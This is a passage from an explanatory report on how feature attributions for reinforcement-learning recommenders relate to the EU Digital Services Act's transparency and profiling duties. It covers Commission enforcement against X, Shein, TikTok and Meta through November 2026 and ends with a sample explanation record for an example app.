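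No single method avoids these difficulties. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that online experiments involve real people, but usually briefly and within limits that platforms set, and that simulations can explore hypothetical situations but depend on assumptions that may not hold for real users. To claim that a policy serves people's preferences, an operator would need at least a long-running comparison group and some measure of what people want besides what they watch.

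### What European law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) is the European Union's main law on online platforms. Article 27 requires platforms that use recommenders to state the "main parameters" in their terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any options for changing them. According to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, these parameters must explain why the system suggests certain information and include the most significant criteria. The law firm Freshfields says in its guide, *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, that platforms must also explain the parameters' relative importance but need not list every one.

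The duty therefore concerns a general description of the system and doesn't create a right to an explanation of each recommendation. A summary of attributions over many visits could help a platform decide which inputs to list and in what order, but the list would depend on how the method removes inputs. For the example app, marginal removal would list only the finished clip, while conditional removal would also list the time of day, even though the policy doesn't use it.

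Neither list would include the app's goal of increasing viewing time, because only features receive credit and the reward is not a feature. The reward is probably the most important thing to tell users about a recommender trained by reinforcement learning, so the platform has to describe it separately.

Article 38 applies to very large platforms, which *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) describes as those that 10% of the EU's population visit each month. These platforms must offer at least one easily accessible option that isn't based on profiling the user, according to *Η ΕΕ ερευνά τη Shein για εθιστικό σχεδιασμό*, a HuffPost Greece report on the retailer Shein. An attribution can help check that personal data doesn't affect that option, but it can't supply the option itself. Off-policy evaluation can estimate how the option would change the time per visit. In the example app, a rule based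 on the hour alone would bring 8.2 minutes per visit instead of 8.6, although lawyers would have to decide whether that rule avoids profiling.

The largest platforms also undergo a yearly third-party audit and must give regulators and approved researchers access to data. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) argues that researcher access adds scrutiny beyond risk assessments and audits, and gives auditors evidence. An outsider with access can recompute the attributions and look for concealment that a platform's own report wouldn't reveal. A study like the one on X could also link people's answers to what the platform showed them.

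| Duty | What an attribution could contribute | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| State the main parameters (Article 27) | Evidence on which inputs matter and how much | Identify the reward, or describe stages outside the explained model |
| Offer an option without profiling (Article 38) | A check for remaining use of personal inputs | Provide the option |
| Assess and reduce risks to users | Evidence on which signals drive repeated recommendations | Show harm to health, or show that a safeguard works |
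| Undergo audits | Results for the auditor to reproduce | Prove that the log or the model is complete |
| Give researchers access to data | An analysis that researchers can repeat | Replace the data |

### Enforcement up to November 2026

The European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, its first fine under the Act. The law firm Goodwin lists the grounds as misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and barriers to researchers who wanted public data. They did not include breaches of Articles 27 or 38. The Commission didn't publish the decision. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that it became public through a committee of the US House of Representatives.

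The Shein case is more relevant to explanations. The Commission opened formal proceedings on 17 February 2026, and Mondaq's *Digital Services Act* (2026) lists a lack of transparency in the recommender as one of three concerns. A decision could clarify how much detail Article 27 of the Act requires.

Other cases concern how recommenders affect people. In February 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* listed the personalised recommender among the features at fault. In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding on Facebook and Instagram, a finding Meta disputes, according to Duffy (2026) in *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds*. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November, concerns the algorithm itself, which the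 Commission says can draw users into repeated videos about sadness, isolation or body image.

According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission found that TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit requests to see less of something. The Commission suggested, among other changes, that TikTok rely more on those requests and stop using viewing time as a signal. TikTok can still respond, and a final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

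An attribution could help test the claim about viewing time by showing how much credit watching a video gets compared with pressing "not interested". Adding a press to a user's history and rerunning the policy would be a more direct test. Neither method would show whether TikTok assessed the risks to users adequately or did enough to reduce them, which are the two questions in the Commission's preliminary findings.

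### A sample explanation record

There seems to be no standard format for recording an explanation. The record below is for the clip that the example app offered in state (1,1). Its version number and dates are invented. The explanation uses marginal removal because the user wants to know what the app used.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Why was the app more likely than usual to offer this evening user a clip? |
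| Policy version | Version 12, including retrieval and business rules. Both items were available. |
| Reference population | 10,000 visits sampled at random from version 12's log for 1–14 June, one entry per visit. The average probability of a clip was 0.5. |
| Method | Exact Shapley values for the probability of a clip, with marginal removal. The features were F (finished the last clip) and E (evening). |
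| Result | The probability was 0.9. F receives +0.40 and E receives 0. |
| Check on changed inputs | With the last clip unfinished, the probability is 0.1. At another time of day, it is still 0.9. |
| Estimated effect on viewing | In this state, clips lead to about 6 more minutes of viewing than films, on average. The estimate uses 1,000 logged decisions. |
| Uncertainty | F's credit: ±0.01, from the sampling of visits. Viewing: ±1 minute, if the log omits no cause of both the offer and the viewing. |
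| Claims not supported | That this particular user would have watched less after a film. That the user has a lasting preference for clips, or had one before using the app. That offers are unrelated to the time of day, since conditional removal gives E 0.12. That the policy is good for users or complies with the law. |
| Valid until | The next retraining, a change to retrieval or business rules, or a clear shift in the average probability of a clip |
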